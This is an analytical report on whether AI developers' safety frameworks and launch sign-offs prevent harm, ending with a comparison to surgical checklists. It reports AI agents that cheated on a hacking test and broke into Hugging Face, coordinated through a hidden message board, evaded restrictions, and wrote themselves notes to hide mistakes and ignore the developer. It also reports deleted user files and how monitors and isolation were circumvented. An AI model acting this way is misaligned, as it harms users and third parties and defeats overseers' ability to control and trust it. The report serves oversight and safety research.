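The August model's two lowest scores were on the tests that did not exist when it launched. Like Challenging Prompts, these tests use deliberately hard cases, so the scores are not failure rates in ordinary use. The lack of a release test for emotional over-reliance is harder to excuse, because the company had written in May that over-reliance was a safety concern and that its research on the subject wasn't yet part of the launch process. In August it made GPT-5 the default model, still without such a test. It said GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o in this area, which may well be true,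 but a model can improve on its predecessor and still do badly when tested.

The size of the later improvement also depends on whether an automated test or clinicians measured it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that undesired replies on the automated mental health test fell from 73 per cent to 8 per cent between August and October. Clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found 39 per cent fewer undesired replies. OpenAI had said that the August model was already better than GPT-4o, so the clinicians should, if anything, have found the larger improvement. They may have used harder cases or stricter standards, and they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Even so, a company that looked only at the automated score would think it was closer to solving the problem than its own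 experts did.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026, that would be 1.35 million people. The company has therefore kept working on how its models handle longer conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that its newest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on a difficult set of long conversations. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI later tested short safety summaries, which give the model context about risks that become clear only over time. With them, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of possible harm to others.

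OpenAI's release tests did not cover emotional reliance or delusions. They covered self-harm but did not detect how the safeguards weakened over a long conversation. Whether OpenAI's response also failed depends on the disputed claims about the 2024 launch.

### Grok's posts and images

xAI has published much less about its launch decisions than OpenAI, so outsiders know more about what Grok did than about who approved it. In July 2025, xAI's framework was still a draft from February. It dealt with malicious use, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and with loss of control. Hateful posts did not fall into either category.

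xAI did have a review process for Grok's standing instructions. In May 2025, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects, the company said someone had changed the instructions without authorisation and circumvented its code review. It promised extra checks on such changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised four days later and blamed a change to the code that gave the bot its instructions, which was separate from the underlying language model. For 16 hours, the change had caused Grok to follow old instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people, and it had repeated extremist views from users' posts. xAI took the bot offline, removed the code, reorganised the system and published the new instructions.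 It released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July but did not publish a model card until August.

The framework required no test for this harm, but adding a hate speech test for new models might not have helped, because the fault lay in the software around the model. xAI would have needed to test the whole product each time it changed the instructions. Under the promises xAI made in May, reviewers should have examined the July change, but the company has not explained whether they missed the danger or never saw the change.

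From late December 2025, users on X asked Grok to edit photos of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. xAI does not seem to have published any test, before the images spread, of whether Grok would undress people in photographs. Its August 2025 framework again concentrated on malicious use and loss of control, while its separate usage policy banned pornographic depictions of real people.

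On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make images of real people in revealing clothing, but subscribers still could. Five days later, it said it had blocked these edits for everyone. xAI's framework had not covered this risk, and its usage policy made users responsible. xAI was also slow to respond after release, taking about two weeks to announce a general block even though the images were public. Without xAI's internal test results, nobody outside the company can say whether it also ignored a warning before launch.

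### Whether frameworks should cover such harms

Companies wrote their frameworks to prevent disasters, so it may seem unfair to count these cases against the frameworks. OpenAI says its safety work covers many harms below its framework's threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention. This argument is serious because reviewers who assess whether a model could help build a biological weapon would have less time for that work if they also had to judge the model's tone. The two subjects also need different experts, and a process designed for a few major launches a year would be slow for frequent small updates. Catastrophic misuse and agents that break out of their controls are fairer tests of the frameworks.

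The defence works only if another policy covers the smaller harms with its own sign-off. OpenAI had such a policy in April 2025. Its safety tests, which included questions about suicide, could block a launch, but they concentrated on malicious users. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, and it had no release test for sycophancy. The Model Spec had a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI did not strictly require models to follow the Spec before release. As late as October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said that production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

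OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework raised a similar problem of handing over responsibility. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its usage rules. The removal probably didn't cause the sycophancy failure ten days later, because the old persuasion tests measured something else. But the removal shows why a company that takes a risk out of its framework should say which test will replace the old one and who can block a launch over the result.

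Some people would go further and put product harms in the framework itself, because small harms add up when a product has hundreds of millions of users. If, hypothetically, a chatbot contributed to one death per million users a year, 900 million users would mean 900 deaths. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real rate. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks would count these deaths, because the total is too low for the Preparedness Framework and the governance framework counts only deaths in a single incident. One reason to leave product harms out is that a company can usually withdraw a harmful update, although this doesn't help people already hurt.

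Companies also can't easily claim that these harms were unforeseen. OpenAI had written about emotional reliance in 2024 and had discussed sycophancy before the April update. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) examined 90 reported AI incidents involving children and found that most fell into categories that child safety guidelines already listed. Reported incidents tend to be extreme, so less obvious harms could be missing from both the incident reports and the guidelines.

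The defence is therefore right about the frameworks but too generous to the companies. A separate sign-off for product harms makes sense if it has its own required tests and someone with the power to refuse approval. OpenAI accepted much of this in May 2025, when it decided to treat model behaviour as a reason to block launches. On this point, its post-mortem is closer to its critics' position than the lawsuits might suggest.

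Some of the harms now have tests before release, but the commitments vary in strength.

| Harm | Before the failure | What the company has since announced |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in ChatGPT | A rule in the Model Spec, with no release test | Sycophancy tests as part of the release process (May 2025) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | A topic for further study | A standard test for future models (October 2025) |
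| Delusions, psychosis and mania | No standard release test | A standard test for future models (October 2025) |
| Self-harm in long conversations | Self-harm tests that missed the weakening of safeguards | Harder and longer test conversations (October 2025 and February 2026), with no stated pass mark |
| Hateful posts by Grok | Review of changes to instructions | New code and published instructions (July 2025), with no new release test |
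| Sexualised images of real people by Grok | A ban in the usage policy | A block on such edits (January 2026), with no new release test |

Companies chose all of these measures themselves and can change them. They can also make a test standard without making it strict. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its baseline testing, but did not say what score would stop a launch, so readers can't tell whether the August model's score of 27.3 per cent on the new mental health test would have prevented its release.

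## Incidents in risk categories the frameworks did cover

Most frameworks cover hacking, and OpenAI's governance framework also covers loss of control. Since 2025, criminals and a state-linked group have used AI agents to carry out real attacks, and OpenAI's own unreleased models have also carried out real attacks. These cases are a fairer test of launch sign-offs than flattery or Grok's images, because companies had already decided that these risks were worth testing for.

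### Criminals and spies using Claude

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude to help decide what to steal and to write the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. Anthropic's report also described another criminal, with little technical skill, who had used Claude to build ransomware and sold it for up to $1,200.

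That November, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude invented some credentials and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for others to verify its account.

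Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, its leading models that summer, in May 2025. Their system card reported a range of hacking tests and concluded that neither model had catastrophically risky hacking abilities. Staff ran the tests because Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed further investigation. The policy set no formal threshold for hacking, so no result would have automatically required stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made cybersecurity a formal category by then.

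A formal risk category might not have changed much. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, whereas $500,000 from each of the 17 victims would total $8.5 million. Anthropic could have been right that its models were not capable of a catastrophe, and a threshold set at that level would have allowed their release. But that conclusion was a poor guide to whether ordinary criminals would find Claude useful. Assessing that risk probably requires a lower threshold.

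Anthropic found both operations by monitoring how people used its models. It banned the accounts and improved its detection methods, and in the espionage case it also notified victims and the authorities. A launch sign-off can require such monitoring, so the sign-off process deserves some credit. But the monitoring limited the harm only after the attackers had broken into several organisations.

### The Hugging Face break-in

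In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but observers told Booth it was the first real case of an AI escaping its developer's control.

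The trouble began two months earlier, during training. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but on 12 May one of them left a note for the others in an internal service for installing software. Others began using the service as a message board, and by 26 May an agent had found a way onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May.

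The people who handled the next warning did not know about it. In early July the agents overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and the company resumed its hacking tests. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. On 19 July, 68 days after the first note, OpenAI received the alert that led it to the intrusion.

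The test helped cause the attack. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the test also checked how a model reached it. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days, but this could not improve their scores because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

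Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and withdrew. Another recognised that it should not harm a real system but carried on after a different agent gave it permission. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this weakness.

The main model in the Hugging Face incident never went through a launch sign-off. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol High in cybersecurity and concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The card is dated 9 July, and agents were inside Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

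The break-in doesn't show that the system card was wrong. The card assessed Sol with the safeguards that customers would get, but OpenAI ran the hacking test with fewer. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. The sign-off may have been sound for the product but irrelevant to the tests OpenAI was running in the same week.

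OpenAI's framework also had a gap here, because it requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. A High rating for the prototype, which was similar in scale to Sol, would not have triggered that requirement.

The prototype arguably deserved a higher rating. Its agents found unknown flaws and used them against several systems without human direction, which is close to OpenAI's description of a Critical model. Yet OpenAI said Astra, rated in September, was the first model it had designated Critical. The prototype's lower rating may have been correct, because the definition requires success against many well-protected systems and the prototype's agents had pooled the work of many separate runs. But a company that tests each model alone could underestimate what agents can do together.

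OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It already used such monitors on many training runs but had not turned them on for these tests. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but it improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they would naturally do well on it. The late-May warning is another reason for caution, because an alert only helps if it reaches someone who understands it and can stop the work.

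Outsiders have few ways to check what happened in May. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident for METR and Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for the history of the missed warning.

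### Six more incidents

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misbehaviour. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports that all of them involved unreleased research models or training runs. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, give the details:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to ignore its developer into 27 of the summaries it used to keep track of long tasks.
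- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model searched for other people's leaked credentials, and made up company earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public websites, in October and January, without asking the user.
- Models exchanged requests and answers across training tasks that OpenAI meant to keep separate.
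- Agents working together put a workbook on public websites, despite instructions to use only local files.

The harm in these cases appears to have been small, and OpenAI warned that they were examples, not a measure of how often its models misbehave. The one rate it gave was for notes of the kind Sol wrote to itself. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, these appeared in roughly 2 per cent of Sol's internal summaries and a much smaller share of Astra's. At Sol's rate, a test of a few hundred summaries would almost certainly have included some, but someone would have had to think to read the summaries to find them.

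OpenAI may also have taken months to recognise some of the cases. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes behaviour observed "in the last six months", but the first uploads were in October, almost a year before the disclosure. Staff may have found these uploads later while searching old records.

OpenAI published the six reports after outsiders had exposed an earlier case. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. The company now has deadlines for disclosing such cases and lets any employee propose one for disclosure.

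Experts disagree about what kind of failure these incidents represent. Many security specialists told Axios that companies could have prevented a number of them with basic cyber controls. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed a combination of missing controls and models that had improved faster than expected. Both explanations could be right, because better barriers would have contained many of the agents, and an agent that followed its instructions would not have tested the barriers.

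At least one warning appeared in a release document. *GPT-5.6*, a post the blogger thezvi wrote after reading Sol's system card before the general release, concluded that the model was too willing to override users' restrictions and had a problem with lying. METR (2026) had also seen Sol cheat during its evaluation in June, and discarding the attempts in which it cheated left no data for several of the longest tasks. But METR's evaluation focused on what Sol could do, and OpenAI's capability thresholds also measure ability, so neither the cheating nor the disregard for restrictions counted towards a threshold.

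After OpenAI released the model, some users lost files and entire databases. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, says Sol deleted them without consent and that OpenAI had warned of potential risks. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of how much data people lost. If it is broadly right, OpenAI detected the problem, told the public and launched anyway. Launching may have been reasonable for a useful product with a known flaw, but a warning in a long technical document does little to protect users who don't read it.

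### Why a check at release can come too late

A launch sign-off works best against harms that begin with public access, such as misuse by strangers. The extortion and espionage campaigns could not have happened without a release. A model that acts on its own becomes a risk earlier, as soon as its developer gives it tools and a task, and there may be no launch decision if the model will never be released.

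Research can also be riskier than public use in some respects. OpenAI gave three reasons in its November account of its safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Models in research haven't finished the safety training and reviews that OpenAI requires for release. Researchers sometimes use much larger set-ups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And during training, models take vast numbers of actions without anyone reviewing each one.

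Some safeguards in a launch file don't protect people during stages such as research testing. A filter on the public version of ChatGPT can't stop an agent in a research test if nobody has installed it there. Hacking tests are particularly difficult to make safe because staff remove safeguards to measure the model's full ability. Having protection in place before the test matters more when the model is more dangerous.

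Internal use falls between research and release. For example, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier, so tests based on their behaviour did not reveal this risk.

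During the pause, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them and missed only low-severity ones. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. The small internal release worked well as a test. But OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked its agents to Hugging Face, so what it learned from one model had not yet prevented an incident involving another.

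The law has a similar problem with timing. California's SB 53 covers risks from internal use, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not apply to the unreleased model behind the break-in. A regulator whose powers begin at release might have had no right to ask about the tests until the damage was done.

### What OpenAI changed

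OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains which safeguards the company relies on at each stage. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, which in effect adds a second sign-off before the launch decision.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
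|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | The internet, internal chat, source code and company systems | Training in safe behaviour, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Training in safe behaviour, filters, outside tests and investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI relies on isolating its models because it does not think it can yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. It uses teams of its own models to look for ways out of that isolation. If a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If that system fails, the output of frontier models also stops.

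An incident on 20 September gives some idea of how well the changes work. An agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap.

This was a great improvement on the 68 days between the first note and the July alert. But 日本時事新聞 reports that it took two and a half hours to stop the agent's work. Whether that broke OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts depends on how the company classified this one, which an auditor could check. The delay also shows why automatic pauses matter, since a fast alarm is much less useful if people take hours to act on it.

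A review between stages can't prevent harm in the first stage, because the model is already running before the review happens. OpenAI said in September that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run, which would move the check earlier still. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they could satisfy its safety requirements.

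In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which the state alleges that agents escaped from testing environments, according to EconoTimes. The state's attorney general does not think voluntary changes are enough and wants a court to order safeguards. The figure is an allegation and may include minor cases, but it suggests that OpenAI has described only a small part of the total in detail.

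### Restricted releases

Companies can also respond to a risk by limiting who gets a model. When a company's own process leads to that decision, as it did with Astra, the decision is some of the best evidence that sign-offs matter.

The limited preview of GPT-5.6 is harder to credit to the sign-off. OpenAI rated all three models in the family High in cybersecurity and biology, so its own process had identified the dangers and required safeguards. But thezvi reports that only people the White House had specifically approved could use GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI's framework does not give any government a role in deciding who may use a model.

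The US government was therefore controlling access at this point, whoever first raised the concern. It may have acted on OpenAI's own test results, in which case the warning came from the sign-off and the government enforced a limit. It may instead have acted on its own concerns. The system card doesn't show which, because a High rating requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards but not to restrict a model to approved users.

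Anthropic divides its 5.1 models into Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. The division concerns biology and cybersecurity, both of which Anthropic tests, so it fits the purpose of a sign-off. It is unclear from this division whether Anthropic's staff or the government first asked for such limits, and the same caution applies to the earlier Claude 5 models.

Restrictions like these are also hard to evaluate afterwards. If no approved user causes harm, the restriction may have kept dangerous people out, or the model may have been less dangerous than the company feared.

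### Biological misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic have put more work into preventing biological misuse than almost any other risk, and there has been no publicly known biological disaster caused with the help of an AI model. The safeguards may have worked well, or the risk may have been low to begin with.

Suppose that without safeguards, AI would contribute to one biological disaster every two years, and that safeguards prevent 90 per cent of them. The expected number is then 0.05 a year. It would be the same if the underlying risk were only one disaster every 20 years and the safeguards did nothing. If disasters occur independently, the chance of a year without one is about 95 per cent in both cases (*e*^−0.05).

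A quiet year therefore does not favour either explanation. Ten quiet years would not either, because both explanations give them a 61 per cent chance. A long quiet period does count against a third possibility, that the risk is high and the safeguards are useless. At an average of one disaster every two years, the chance of five quiet years would be only 8 per cent.

Researchers would need to see what happens without the safeguards to separate the first two explanations. Anthropic accidentally created a similar situation when it left contractors' chats without its biological weapons filters. But contractors doing paid work are very unlikely to be planning an attack, so even finding no harm in those chats would be weak evidence of what the public would do without the filters.

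Evidence about the steps before an incident is more useful. Researchers can measure how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, how long skilled testers need to get past the filters, and how often real users make suspicious requests. Anthropic's randomised trial concerns the danger from the model itself, while one tester's report of needing 40 person-hours to bypass the company's filters concerns the strength of the safeguard, so neither result can replace the other. Both results come from particular models at particular times, and a new model could help an attacker much more.

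### The cases compared

The table sorts the cases by coverage, detection and response, and by when the harm or misbehaviour occurred.

| Case | Coverage | Detection | Response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion and espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic tested hacking but had no formal threshold | Launch tests found no catastrophic ability; monitoring later found the misuse | Bans and better detection after the attacks | After release |
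| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Existing tests missed the behaviour | Staff saw it during limited internal use | OpenAI paused access and added tests and monitoring | Internal use |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Hacking and loss of control were listed, but checks focused on release | Staff saw signs in late May; the decisive alert came on 19 July | The early warning didn't stop the tests; major changes followed the attack | Training and testing |
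| OpenAI's six incidents, disclosed September 2026 | Loss of control was listed in one framework from May 2026 | OpenAI found them, some perhaps months later | Public reports and new disclosure rules | Training and research |
| Outside chatbot contact, September 2026 | New research monitoring covered it | Within 15 minutes | Work stopped after 2.5 hours; wider pause until 1 October | Training |
| Files deleted by GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | No capability threshold applied | OpenAI had warned of potential risks | Release went ahead | After release |
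| GPT-5.6 preview, 2026 | Hacking and biology were formal categories | OpenAI rated the models High | Access only for users approved by the White House | Before general release |
| Astra, 2026 | Hacking was a formal category | OpenAI's tests indicated Critical ability | Delay, stronger safeguards and restricted access | Before release |
| Biological misuse | A formal category at OpenAI and Anthropic | Tests measure ability, but no known disaster exists to compare them with | Filters and access limits, with an unknown effect on disasters | No known disaster |

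## Whether passing a sign-off predicts fewer problems

A list of failures can't show whether launch sign-offs work, because it leaves out every model that passed and caused no known trouble. A sign-off can miss several problems and still be informative if releases with a clean pass go wrong much less often than releases whose sign-off raised doubts. To find out, someone has to count both kinds of release and record what happened after each.

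### A two-by-two test

Doctors assess a diagnostic test by sorting patients into four groups, by whether they tested positive and whether they turned out to have the disease. Researchers could sort AI releases the same way. But companies seldom release a model that has failed outright, so the practical comparison is between models that met every condition and models that passed with a waiver for a condition they had not met.

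Suppose a researcher has complete records of 20 releases. These figures are invented.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed fully | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Passed with a waiver | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Sensitivity is the share of problem releases that the sign-off had flagged. Here it flagged one of seven, or 14 per cent. After a clean sign-off, a customer would most want to know the rate of problems among releases that passed, which was six out of 18, or 33 per cent. Among releases given waivers, the rate was 50 per cent.

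Sensitivity and the rate of problems among passes can each mislead on their own. A company that attached a waiver to all 20 releases would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent, but its sign-off would be useless. The rate of problems among passes would be low at a company whose models rarely caused trouble, even if its reviewers approved everything unread.

In the example, the gap between 33 and 50 per cent is weak evidence that the company's reviewers can spot a risky model. If the sign-off had no predictive value and the seven problems fell on the 20 releases at random, the chance that both waived releases would have no problems is 13/20 × 12/19, or 41 per cent. At least one of the two would therefore have a problem 59 per cent of the time.

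If the true rates were 33 and 50 per cent, a researcher would need about 270 releases, split evenly between full passes and waivers, for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them. With nine full passes for every waiver, as in the example, the researcher would need more than 700.

### Why AI launches can't yet settle the matter

METR counted only twelve companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025. If each made five major releases a year, they would take about twelve years to reach 700 releases, and by then they would have rewritten their rules many times. Almost every model the public sees has passed its sign-off. Outsiders seldom learn when a model fails or a company waives a condition, so the second row of the table is nearly empty.

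Stronger and more popular models have more incidents, however strict their sign-offs were. If one model has 500 million users and 50 incidents, and another has 5 million users and two incidents, the first has 25 times as many incidents but a quarter of the rate per user. Companies also test their strongest models hardest, so a simple count of incidents could make strict sign-offs look harmful.

Incident counts also depend on how openly companies report. If one company has ten incidents and reports eight, while another has 20 and reports four, the safer company appears to have twice as many. OpenAI accounts for many of the best-documented incidents partly because it has described them in detail, and even OpenAI did not disclose the German wiki posts until outsiders had found them. Disclosure may be getting worse. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that companies' average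 score on a transparency index rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about their models' effects after release.

The hardest problem is that when a sign-off prevents harm, it also removes the evidence that the model was dangerous. Suppose the company in the invented example had also held back three models, each of which would have caused serious harm. The sign-off would then have caught four dangerous models out of ten, a sensitivity of 40 per cent. The table would still show one out of seven, because the three models were never released. Something similar happens when a warning leads to better safeguards. Astra counts as a pass, and if it causes no serious harm, it will look the same in the table as a model that was never dangerous.

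Overall incident trends can't isolate the effect of sign-offs either, because models, users and reporting habits all changed while companies were adopting frameworks. Williams and Scurrell cite the AI Index's counts of 149 reported incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The number of companies with frameworks also more than doubled in 2025. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, compared an index of incidents with one of usage and found that usage was rising substantially faster, so the rate of incidents per use may have fallen. But the incident index mixes actual harms with thwarted misuse and unproven claims in lawsuits. Williams and Scurrell also consider the AI Index's counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only of grave events.

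Researchers could check whether companies with better safety policies have fewer incidents, but no published study appears to have compared framework scores or safety-index grades with incident counts. Stelling and colleagues explicitly assume that better frameworks reduce risk when they estimate how much companies could gain by adopting one another's best practices.

Anyone attempting the comparison would first have to choose an index, and the indexes give different scores. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. Another index, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, partly because it covers more than the text of a framework. The comparison could also be circular. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) grades companies partly on current harms, so its overall grades might predict incidents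 because they already reflect some.

A survey by the consultancy EY linked governance measures, such as oversight committees and real-time monitoring, to fewer risks. But it covers companies that use AI, not the few that develop the leading models. A well-run company may also set up a committee and avoid trouble without the committee being the reason.

The evidence about individual tests is better. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. A launch file with only those scores would have looked much the same before and after the change. This is a reason to doubt sign-offs that rely on general benchmarks,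 but companies also run more specific safety tests, which might have detected the difference.

### Surgical checklists

Medicine offers a fuller test, because hospitals do the same operations thousands of times and count the deaths. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item World Health Organization (WHO) checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to check items aloud, such as the patient's identity and allergies, whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, and whether all the needles and sponges are accounted for.

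The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5 per cent among 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8 per cent among 3,955 patients afterwards. The complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety steps, including the antibiotics and the sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent, which suggests one way the list could have saved lives.

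The study had no control group, however, and each hospital also had a local investigator in charge, support from its managers, training, and feedback on its weak points. The improvement may have come from the whole campaign rather than the checklist alone. The improvement was also less certain in the four hospitals in high-income countries, where the fall in deaths from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent could have been due to chance.

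Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly, and its use in Ontario allowed a much larger test. In July 2010, the Canadian province began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 216,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced a checklist.

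| | WHO study: before | WHO study: after | Ontario: before | Ontario: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The WHO study counted deaths in hospital, while the Ontario study counted deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery. Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had some effect. If the fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about six fewer deaths per 10,000 operations, which would be well worth a few minutes of a surgical team's time. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase, which excludes anything close to the near-halving in the WHO study.

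Urbach was not surprised and, according to Healthy Debate (2015), doubted that a large improvement was realistic when Ontario's operating rooms already had high standards. This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71 per cent, slightly above the rate in the WHO study, and it fell only to 1.58 per cent. The rate therefore had room to fall, though perhaps a checklist could not prevent the kinds of deaths that were occurring.

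Urbach and colleagues also suggest that earlier studies had exaggerated the benefit. People often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it. At the time, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. Canadian doctors who had helped introduce the checklist replied in an article published by Longwoods that the study's methods and conclusions troubled them and that they feared patients would suffer as a result.

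Another explanation is that many teams in Ontario did not really use the list. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010, but the province had not required formal team training. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote an editorial on the study, thought such figures implausible.

Results from a Dutch hospital, which Urbach and colleagues discuss, offer some support for this explanation. After the checklist became compulsory, staff completed all of it in only 39 per cent of operations, and the odds of death fell only for the patients in those operations. But staff may have skipped items in the most urgent cases, when the patient was already more likely to die. Similarly, if AI companies complete every item for easy, low-risk releases but skip items for difficult ones, a complete launch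 file will predict fewer problems even if completing the items prevented none.

### What the records leave out

Several research teams have compared hospital records with what staff actually did. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, watched videos of 45 operations in a Copenhagen operating room. Giles, Munn and colleagues (2017) sent trained observers into 11 Australian hospitals for *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres*. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) audited a single hospital in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*

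| Study | Measure | In the records | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Møller and colleagues | Items completed | 89% | 47% |
| Giles and colleagues | Items completed | 86% | 27% |
| Brown and colleagues | Compliance with the checklist | 100% | 3.5% |

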